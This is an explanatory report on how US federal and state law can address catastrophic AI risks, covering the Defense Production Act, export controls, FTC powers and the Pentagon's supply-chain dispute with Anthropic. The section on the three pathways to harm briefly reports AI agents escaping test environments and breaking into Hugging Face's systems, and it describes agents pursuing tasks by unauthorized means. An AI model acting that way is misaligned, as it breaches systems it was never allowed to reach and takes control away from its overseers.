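# US law and civil security risks from advanced AI: federal powers, state powers and the gap between them

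## What civil security means and who has the power to protect it

Civil security is the protection of people, infrastructure and public order inside a country from severe harm. It differs from military defense, which deals with armed enemies, although the two overlap when a foreign state attacks a power grid or a hospital network. In the United States, the phrase is a policy term with no settled legal definition, and no federal or state AI statute uses it as a legal category. Legislators writing laws about the most capable AI systems use a narrower term, "catastrophic risk", for a foreseeable risk of harm that exceeds a stated number of casualties or amount of damage and arises in one of the ways the law lists.

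Those systems come from a handful of companies. Statutes call a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models a "frontier developer", and the legal test is usually how much computing power the training used. Such a model can write software, explain laboratory science and, when it runs as an "agent", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. If a model helps somebody spread a disease, or breaks into a hospital's network on its own, Congress, the federal agencies, the state where the developer has its offices and every state where people get hurt all have a stake. The Constitution gives the federal and state governments different powers, and that division determines much of what American law can do about AI.

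### From civil defense to civil security

The older American name for civil security was civil defense. President Franklin Roosevelt set up an Office of Civil Defense in May 1941, before the country entered the Second World War, and the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950 later turned the effort toward a Soviet nuclear attack. In the 1950s and 1960s, according to *Citizen Preparedness Campaign* (Bloom, 2007), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, the federal government concentrated on international threats, while state and local governments kept responsibility for natural and other disasters. President Jimmy Carter brought the two kinds of work together in 1979, when he gave the new Federal Emergency Management Agency charge of hazards of every kind. Congress repealed the 1950 act in 1994. Federal agencies, states and local governments also stopped using the name as civil defense offices became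 today's emergency management agencies, according to the research organization CNA (2025).

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the term "homeland security" took its place, and people disagreed about what that meant too. *Changing Homeland Security*, a 2008 article, listed at least seven defensible definitions, including a locally directed effort that means something different in each jurisdiction, an element of national security, and a symbol that officials use to justify curtailing civil liberties.

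Amanda Dory brought "civil security" into this discussion with *Civil Security* (2003), a report on Americans and the challenge of homeland security for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. In an article for *The Washington Quarterly* the same year, she argued that the government had to educate and involve the public, using the anthrax letters, the Washington sniper and the SARS outbreak as her cases. She thought the effort so far was limited, confused and often contradictory, and she looked to Cold War civil defense for lessons. Civil security in Dory's sense is therefore largely about what ordinary citizens know and do.

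George Franco, a retired Army Special Forces officer, wants to revive that sense of civil security for AI in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). When a disaster such as a flood hits one region of the United States, crews and supplies usually come from unaffected regions. An AI-enabled attack could strike many regions at once and leave outside help in short supply, so Franco wants trained volunteers, local stockpiles, and hospitals that can treat mass casualties while their computers are impaired. Past participation in civil defense gives some reason for caution about how far this can go. Bloom reported survey research finding that only 9 percent of American adults took an active part in civil defense during the Second World War, and that another 9 percent signed up but did not take part. In July 1961, at a tense point in the Cold War, 5 percent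 told Gallup that they had changed anything at home to protect it against nuclear attack.

A household with a generator and stored water is better off after an attack, but it can do nothing about the AI model that made the attack possible. For AI, the term "civil security" also has to cover what a government may require of a developer before anything goes wrong, and what it may do to the developer, the user or the system afterwards.

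### Three pathways to severe harm

Lawmakers and companies now list much the same dangers. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* names cyber threats, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and loss of control. OpenAI also lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. This is mainly a reason the other dangers might arrive sooner than governments expect, rather than a separate kind of harm.

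The weapons pathway depends on knowledge. Somebody who wants to spread a pathogen has to obtain it, grow it, keep it alive and disperse it, and people trained to solve the problems at each step are fairly rare. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington research institute, reports the fear that advanced models will give more people this knowledge. In September 2026 Franco still described AI help with biological weapons as a possibility, and he ranked a cyberattack above it as the most pressing threat. That ranking is his informed judgment, and he did not test any models.

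A cyberattack on infrastructure also has steps: the attacker finds a flaw in software, writes code to exploit it, and moves through the victim's network to something that matters. In 2021, ransomware that hit Colonial Pipeline's billing and accounting was enough to disrupt the flow of oil to the East Coast. A model that finds flaws quickly shortens the early steps, and by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos was so good at finding them that the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve met bank chief executives to discuss it. Franco adds that companies were soon using Chinese models with similar abilities. Those models were "open-weight", meaning anyone can download, alter and run them without the developer's help, so rules that bind only American developers cannot keep attackers from using them.

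An AI agent can cause harm outside human control even when no attacker is involved. It may receive a legitimate task and pursue it by means that nobody authorized, while the people in charge notice late or cannot stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI (2026)), Anthropic, Meta and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures.

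These pathways raise different legal questions. A person who builds a nerve agent with a model's help commits a crime that federal prosecutors already know how to charge. When an AI agent breaks into a company's systems without instructions, there is no human intruder to charge, and the legal questions become what the developer's staff knew, what they had tested and whom they told.

Experts disagree about how likely these harms are at catastrophic scale. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which followed Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 request to a group of scholars for guidance, notes this disagreement and warns that harms could be severe and in some cases irreversible. CNAS concedes the usual objection to early legislation, that most early proposals will rest on projection, and recommends against burdensome rules. But it rejects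 waiting for a disaster, because effective safeguards take time to develop. It also argues that an AI disaster could derail AI for decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed nuclear energy. This reasoning strongly supports preparation, but any particular mandate needs further justification, because a badly chosen rule also takes time to undo.

### What Washington may do and what the states may do

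Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, most of them in Article I, Section 8. The one that matters most for AI is the commerce power, the authority to regulate trade among the states and with foreign nations. Since the late 1930s the Supreme Court has generally read it to cover economic activity that, added up across the country, substantially affects interstate trade. The power has limits, and in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools, partly because carrying a gun there was not economic activity. It is hard to argue seriously that frontier AI falls outside the commerce power, since a developer buys chips from abroad, runs its models in data centers in several states and sells to customers throughout the country.

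The spending power lets Congress spend money for the general welfare and attach conditions to it. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Court allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) it held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money, which left them no real choice. Congress could therefore pay states to train teams for AI emergencies and attach conditions, so long as states could realistically refuse. Congress can also declare war, raise and support armed forces, and pass laws "necessary and proper" to those ends. In practice, these defense powers have let it exert extensive control over civilian industry.

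Congress has no general power to make people safer. That power, called the police power, belongs to the states, and it is the authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of the people within a state. In FEE's *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2026), an opinion piece, Kevin Frazier and Antoine Langrée give zoning, professional licenses and law enforcement as everyday examples and quarantine as the classic one. They also write that federal authority and individual rights limit the power, so a court will typically ask whether a state law stays within the state's geographic reach and whether it addresses a real threat to residents without restricting them more than it needs to.

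On that test, Frazier and Langrée think the AI safety statutes of California and New York are especially open to challenge, because they regulate laboratories before anyone deploys a model in the state and because the protection they give residents is diffuse. The geographical objection has some force against a state that tries to govern training far outside its borders, but much less against California, where many of the leading developers are based. The objection about diffuse protection goes too far, because a risk to everybody is also a risk to the state's residents.

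The federal government and the states can often regulate the same conduct. In 1886, in *Morgan's Steamship Co. v. Louisiana Board of Health*, the Supreme Court let Louisiana charge ships for quarantine inspection even though the ships carried interstate and foreign trade. The Court reasoned that the state's rules could stand until Congress displaced them. Congress can do so because Article VI of the Constitution makes valid federal law the "supreme Law of the Land". A state law gives way when it conflicts with a valid federal law, or when federal law validly forbids states to regulate the subject. Lawyers call this preemption.

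Congress can override a state's law, but it cannot make the state carry out a federal one. This limit is known as the rule against commandeering. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not force states to choose between regulating radioactive waste on federal instructions and taking ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress could not order local law enforcement officers to run background checks on gun buyers. Under this rule, the federal government could send its own inspectors into a data center in Texas if a statute authorized the inspection. It could also ask or pay Texas to send state inspectors, but it could not order Texas to do so.

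An outbreak shows how awkward the split between federal and state powers can be. In The New Republic's *Under Control* (2001), the lawyer Gordon Lederman imagined an anthrax attack that infects ten thousand people in New York. He thought it would inevitably become a federal problem, since so many casualties would overwhelm a state. Yet the states have primary responsibility for making and enforcing public health law, and *Under Control* concluded that the federal government could not simply take over. It can still provide money, laboratories and investigators without doing so. An AI system that helped cause the outbreak would add to the difficulty, because its developer might well be in a different state from the patients.

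### Statutes, rules and executive orders

A constitutional power has no effect until someone uses it in the proper legal form. At the federal level, the strongest form is a statute. A bill becomes a statute when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each house vote to override a veto. A statute can bind companies and individuals directly, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down or it expires.

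An agency rule ranks below a statute. Congress gives a department or commission authority over a subject, and the agency fills in the detail. Normally the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule, which binds private parties much as a statute does. A court can set the rule aside if the agency went beyond what Congress authorized. An agency therefore cannot make binding rules for frontier AI without a relevant statute, however expert its staff.

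An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, and federal officials must follow it if it is lawful. To bind anyone outside the government, the president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman, facing a strike, ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, arguing that the war effort needed steel. The Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful because no statute authorized it and the Constitution gave the president no such power.

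Recent AI orders fit the pattern. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, on AI innovation and security sets up a voluntary government review of developers' most capable models before release. His order of December 11, 2025, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and created a task force to bring the lawsuits, but the order cannot void a state statute; a court has to find a legal ground for that. A president can also easily rescind an earlier order without a vote in Congress, as Trump did on taking office with Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main AI order, which was issued in 2023 and addressed frontier models. Governors work under similar constraints. In his 2023 AI order, Governor Newsom told California's agencies to examine what authority existing law gave them.

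### Federal power without a statute, state statutes without national reach

Congress could regulate frontier AI under the commerce power, but it has passed no general statute that does so. According to a May commentary in The Washington Times (2026), no agency has authority to review a model before release, and no statute defines "too dangerous to release". The June order did not change that, since a developer can decline the review. General federal statutes on weapons, hacking and national emergencies do apply to AI, so the commentary overstates the problem when it calls the federal tool kit "nearly empty". But those statutes were not written for a developer who has harmed nobody yet, and they also leave gaps after harm has occurred. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, points out that no federal plan governs what should happen when a system crosses a dangerous capability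 threshold.

State legislatures have been far busier. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) counted more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and almost 150 of the 2025 bills became law. These totals are a poor measure of protection against catastrophe because, as Curl and Rozenshtein complain, journalists use "AI legislation" for laws on everything from deepfakes to biased decision systems to rogue AI. Only a few of the statutes deal with severe harm from frontier models, and the best known of these are in California and New York.

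Such a statute can be effective, because a company that wants to do business in California has strong reasons to comply and may well follow the same safety procedures everywhere. But the state has no authority over a developer with no connection to it, runs no intelligence service, and cannot negotiate with Beijing over the open-weight models that Franco worries about. These limits would remain even if all fifty states passed the same law.

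For now, voluntary cooperation from companies fills part of the gap. CNAS doubts that this will last, because voluntary information sharing with the federal government already faces hurdles and companies will have more to lose from openness as competition and the stakes grow. It also notes that private firms lack the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage these risks for the country. CNAS therefore wanted officials to prepare a plan for mandatory testing and disclosure in case the voluntary arrangements fail. Only Congress could give such a plan full legal force, and the pending bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

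Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a RAND Corporation study, reported a perception that comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years, and suggested that decision-makers might do well to focus on steps that need no federal involvement. That advice holds only while state laws remain in force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress could displace state laws before a federal system is ready, leaving the country with neither. Congress can preempt state law with a single sentence, but the evaluation methods and certified assessors that a federal system would depend on do not yet exist and will take years to build.

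## Federal powers to compel AI companies under existing statutes

Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI, so a president who wants to compel a developer to act must rely on laws written for other purposes. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 LawAI memorandum, reviews many such laws, on subjects from war production to copyright, and concludes that together they could not produce a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI. Some of them can still force a company to hand over test results or to serve the government before its other customers, and officials have already used or threatened to use several against AI companies.

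### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to speed up production for the Korean War. It later widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a president no longer needs a military purpose to use it.

The Defense Production Act's strongest powers to compel companies are in Title I. The president can require a company to perform a government contract before anyone else's if he deems this necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what conditions. Six federal agencies exercise these powers for him under rules administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An agency rates a contract DO or DX, and the company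 must fill DX orders before DO orders and both before unrated work. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used these ratings to get masks and ventilators on a government timetable. In an AI emergency, they could use them to claim computing capacity from a cloud company, for example to run models that search for the software flaws an attacker is exploiting. That would be a conventional use of the Act and hard to challenge.

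Priority orders are much less useful against a dangerous model, because they speed up delivery when the danger is that the developer is about to release the model. BIS's rules also generally let a company reject these orders if it does not supply what is ordered or if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale.

Those limits became important on February 24, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Lawfare, 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought that Hegseth probably meant Title I. He argued that President Biden's earlier use of the Act for AI made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the Act does not cover AI at all, but did not make every demand lawful. An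 order for faster access to the Claude that Anthropic already sold would only move the government ahead of other customers. An order to build a version without the two restrictions is harder to defend, because Anthropic did not supply that version to anyone.

The allocation power looks better suited to stopping an activity. According to the LawAI memorandum, Commerce could in theory reserve scarce chips for developers that meet licensing conditions, or order other developers to prioritize different work over training dangerous models. But no administration has used allocation since the end of the Cold War, and the memorandum calls this approach unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. The Act also limits the president's power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026),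 the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. Advanced chips might pass that test, but a trained model probably would not, because its developer can copy it at almost no cost.

Title III of the Act authorizes funding rather than orders. In October 2026 President Trump invoked the Act to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Officials could attach safety conditions to a similar subsidy for chip production, but a frontier developer that dislikes the conditions can raise money elsewhere.

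Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. It is the part of the Act that a president has used on frontier AI developers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally uses it to survey industries. The bureau last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, and in November 2026 it announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing firms with the Pentagon, according to Newsroom America. Biden's Executive Order 14110 went further by directing Commerce to require ongoing reports from developers of the most powerful models on their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their safety test results.

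The Commerce Department said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring AI companies to report. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from any company planning a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations or acquiring a computing cluster above a set size. The rule was not final when Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which removed the instruction the rule was meant to carry out. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could require reports again.

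Critics of the reporting requirement argued that the Act is about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was no national emergency. The LawAI memorandum rightly calls both arguments legally dubious, since section 705 does not require an emergency and a demand for a report restricts nothing. A better objection is that earlier industry surveys were one-time requests, while Biden's order required reports indefinitely. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush complained that even peacetime surveys under section 705 intruded too far into the lives of business owners. A one-time demand for test results therefore has a firmer legal footing than a permanent reporting system.

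The Defense Production Act is in force as of early December 2026, but most of it expires on Friday, December 11. The expiry date had been September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress extended it in section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill, which Trump signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). As the new deadline approached, lawmakers had not yet agreed on overall spending levels, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported, though the White House was already requesting provisions for another stopgap. A lapse is a real possibility, since the Act lapsed as recently as October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

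If the Defense Production Act lapsed, Title I and section 705 would expire. Section 708 would remain, as one of four provisions that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as exempt from the expiry date. It lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits for carrying them out. Competing AI developers could use such an agreement to set shared safety standards or even to pause training.

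A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. Under the House bill, a president concerned about an AI model would have to declare an emergency before issuing any priority order.

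### Emergency economic powers and export controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The Treasury Department uses these powers for most financial sanctions. In January 2024, the Commerce Department relied on them to propose that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

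IEEPA gives the president strong powers over foreign buyers but weak ones over an American company selling to Americans. Government lawyers could cite a developer's foreign shareholders or customers as the foreign interest the statute requires, and courts have often read "interest" broadly in sanctions cases. The government would still have to show a foreign threat, even though the danger might come from a model trained in California and a user in Ohio. Congress also barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. It is an open question whether model weights count as informational material.

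Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license to send listed items abroad, even when there is no emergency. Its list has more than 3,000 entries, and BIS has used this power since 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips. It can also require licenses for exports to named companies, and for exports that the seller knows will help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. A rule normally takes months, but BIS can immediately require a license for a particular transaction by writing to the company. Congress exempted most of this work from the usual rulemaking procedures and from ordinary court review of agency decisions, so a company that objects to a control has few quick remedies.

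In January 2025, BIS issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

A future rule of the same kind would leave large gaps. Export controls generally do not cover software that its owner has already published without restriction, so they cannot recall an open-weight model. A developer that keeps its weights on a server in the United States can also answer questions from users abroad without exporting the weights. And a license requirement would not restrict sales to Americans inside the United States, the users who matter most for civil security.

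### Communications and consumer protection

Some discussions of an AI "off switch" cite section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, the president can close radio stations or have the government use them. The same subsection covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, as every server does, but it describes them as suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added those words in 1951 because it feared that enemy bombers would navigate by American transmitters. The power over wire communication, including the cables that connect a data center to the internet, applies only during a war or the threat of one. Even then, an order to close those cables would disconnect everyone else who relied on them, and it would not affect copies of the model elsewhere.

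The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by contrast, needs no emergency to act and already has authority over nearly every company that sells AI. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

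The FTC can demand information before it accuses anyone. Section 6(b) lets it order companies to file special reports, and in September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies about companion chatbots. It can also issue civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas and are enforceable in court. In 2026 the agency began an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. At this stage the FTC can compel documents and answers, but it would have to bring a case or reach a settlement to change what a company does.

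Consumer protection law is an awkward fit for severe harm. If somebody uses a model to attack a water system, the victims may never have heard of the developer. The FTC may still be able to bring an unfairness claim, as it has against sellers of phone-monitoring apps on behalf of the people whom buyers secretly tracked. A deception claim is simpler if a developer publicly promised to withhold a model with certain abilities and then released one, but it is harder for the FTC to act against a developer that made no promise.

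### How courts read old statutes applied to new problems

All these powers depend on how judges interpret the statutes, and the Supreme Court has recently made it harder for the government to defend its own interpretations. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's expertise and must still respect a choice that Congress clearly left to the executive. The DPA leaves the president such a choice when it refers to what the president "deems" necessary, so the government would rely on that word and could no longer rely much on ambiguity elsewhere in the Act.

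The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle to ambitious uses. When the executive claims a power of great economic or political significance, courts look for clear authorization from Congress, and they are especially suspicious when officials find the power in an old statute that nobody had read that way before. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 2021 against a nationwide pause on evictions based on a 1944 public health law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal under a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act. An AI licensing system built on the DPA's allocation clause would look similar to a judge, because it would use a 1950 clause, unused for decades, to govern a whole industry.

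The Court extended this skepticism to presidential emergency powers in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. On February 20, 2026, it held by 6 to 3 that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three relied on an ordinary reading of the text, so a challenger can win without the doctrine. The ruling did not affect IEEPA's power to block transactions. A president could still use IEEPA to forbid a developer from dealing with a foreign group, but would have trouble using it to regulate AI generally.

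Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Judges tend to give the executive more room when it claims a military need, and the year's biggest legal dispute between the federal government and an AI company shows how much that can matter.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and had put its models on classified networks. The Defense Department wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described the possible use of the Defense Production Act on February 27, 2026. The government turned to procurement law instead that same day, when Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On March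 3, Hegseth formally found that the company was a "supply chain risk".

Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic. The first, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and lets an agency head exclude a supplier from certain technology contracts. Hegseth had to find that excluding the company was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also invoked an urgent need, which let him act without first giving the company notice and a chance to respond. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in the department's work. The second statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, applies only to defense systems and defines supply chain risk more narrowly.

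Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in a preliminary ruling on March 26 and again in a final ruling on August 27. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government had also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and had banned defense contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Lin called the record behind these actions "slim". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that section 3252 covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin held that a company openly enforcing its contract terms did not meet that description. She also found that the department had violated Anthropic's First Amendment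 rights, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The case over section 4713 went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused on April 8 to suspend the designation. In its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts this with Lin's March ruling, which was more favorable to Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges heard argument on May 19. On September 25 they ruled 2 to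 1 for the government.

The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words imply a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation whatever Anthropic's reason. He thought the department could reasonably fear that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he also rejected the First Amendment claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on AI policy.

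Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a security threat. Her reading fits the statute's purpose better. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if refusal training alone counts as manipulation, the definition covers the whole industry and the only remaining limit is the secretary's judgment about risk. The literal text supports the majority, however, since Congress wrote "any person" in this statute and "an adversary" in the other.

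Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On November 18, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case could still go to the Supreme Court.

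Both statutes let the government stop buying from a developer and make its contractors stop too, but neither lets it order a developer to do anything. The power to exclude a developer gives officials considerable leverage over a company that wants government work, and in this case they used it to get safety restrictions removed. Officials could in principle use the same wording to exclude a supplier whose model behaves dangerously, but the model would stay on sale to everyone else.

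### Could a president take over an AI company?

A government takeover of an AI company would be the most complete form of control, and LawAI's *AI Nationalization* (August 2026) examines the subject. The obvious precedent is *Youngstown*, in which the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against President Truman's seizure of steel mills. The details should worry a modern president even more than the result, because Truman had statutes that allowed seizures under certain conditions, including Title II of the DPA. His lawyers told the Court that the Title II procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis, and they relied instead on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

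Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case provides the usual test of presidential power. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when he acts against what Congress has decided. When Congress has been silent, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on events as much as on legal theory. Truman's action failed this test, partly because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

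Today's president has less statutory power to take over companies than Truman had. Congress let Title II of the DPA, which allowed the government to requisition property, expire in 1953. The surviving titles let a president direct and finance a company's production but not own the company, although the opinion newsletter Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* recalls that Senator Phil Gramm once called the DPA "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". A section of the 1948 draft law still allows the government to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. That section covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for military use or for the atomic energy program, a description that poorly fits a chatbot with millions of civilian customers.

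Cost is another obstacle to seizing an AI company. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and Bloomberg Government put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February 2026. Only Congress can appropriate a sum like that. The government might also struggle to keep the company's staff. Truman's commerce secretary kept the steel mills running by ordering the companies' own presidents to manage them for the government, but AI researchers could resign and find other work within days.

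Most of these problems disappear if the owners consent. In August 2025 the federal government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants that Congress had already funded. H.R. 7688 would limit the use of DPA money for similar investments. However, a president who wanted to control a developer without its consent would need a new statute.

### Stopping a release next week

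Suppose a frontier developer announces that it will release a new model to the American public in seven days. Its own tests show that the model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. The government asks for a delay under its voluntary testing arrangements, and the company refuses. Prosecutors see no crime they could charge before someone misuses the model.

Many officials would turn first to the DPA. If Congress has renewed it, they could use a section 705 subpoena to demand the test results within days and learn how serious the problem is. A priority order could require the company to run government work on its computers before other work. If that order were large enough to leave no capacity for the launch, a judge would probably see it as a ban disguised as a purchase. An allocation order would address the launch more directly, but it would face objections under both the Act's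 scarcity condition and the major questions doctrine. If Congress has let the Act lapse on December 11, officials would have none of these options.

BIS could write to the company at once and require a license before it sends the weights abroad or shares them with foreign nationals. The company could comply fully and still open the model to Americans on schedule. Under IEEPA, the president could also ban dealings with particular foreign customers, but this wouldn't stop the domestic release either. The Pentagon could refuse to buy the model. Section 606 would help only in a war or if a radio station were involved.

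The FTC comes closest to being able to delay the release of a dangerous model. It can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order when it has reason to believe that a company is about to break the laws it enforces, and judges can rule on such requests within days. The agency would argue that releasing the model is likely to cause injury that victims cannot avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The company would reply that a crime committed by someone else is not an unfair practice by the company. It would also make a good major questions argument, that Congress never gave a consumer protection agency the power to license AI. But the FTC would be claiming far less power than a licensing system requires if it sought a single order against one product, based on the company's own test results. It would therefore have a reasonable chance of winning a short delay, and a better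 chance if the company had publicly promised never to release such a model.

If the company planned to post the weights for anyone to download, the export letter would matter more, because putting unpublished software on the internet can count as an export. BIS would have to act before the files went up, because afterward the exclusion for published software would generally apply and people around the world would already have copies. The company would argue that the First Amendment protects publication as speech.

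## Voluntary federal testing and the White House agreements

Officials avoid most of these legal difficulties when a developer shows the government its model before release and agrees to delay the release if the tests go badly. The federal government has sought this cooperation since 2023. It has testing agreements with individual companies, a cyber review under the June 2026 security order, and a White House accord in which companies promise to police themselves. No law requires a company to take part in any of them.

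### CAISI and its testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute agreed to suggest ways to make the models safer.

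The office continued to operate after Biden's AI order ended. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. In May 2026 the government announced that it had also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their new models before release. Officials described these agreements as renegotiated versions of Biden-era ones, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

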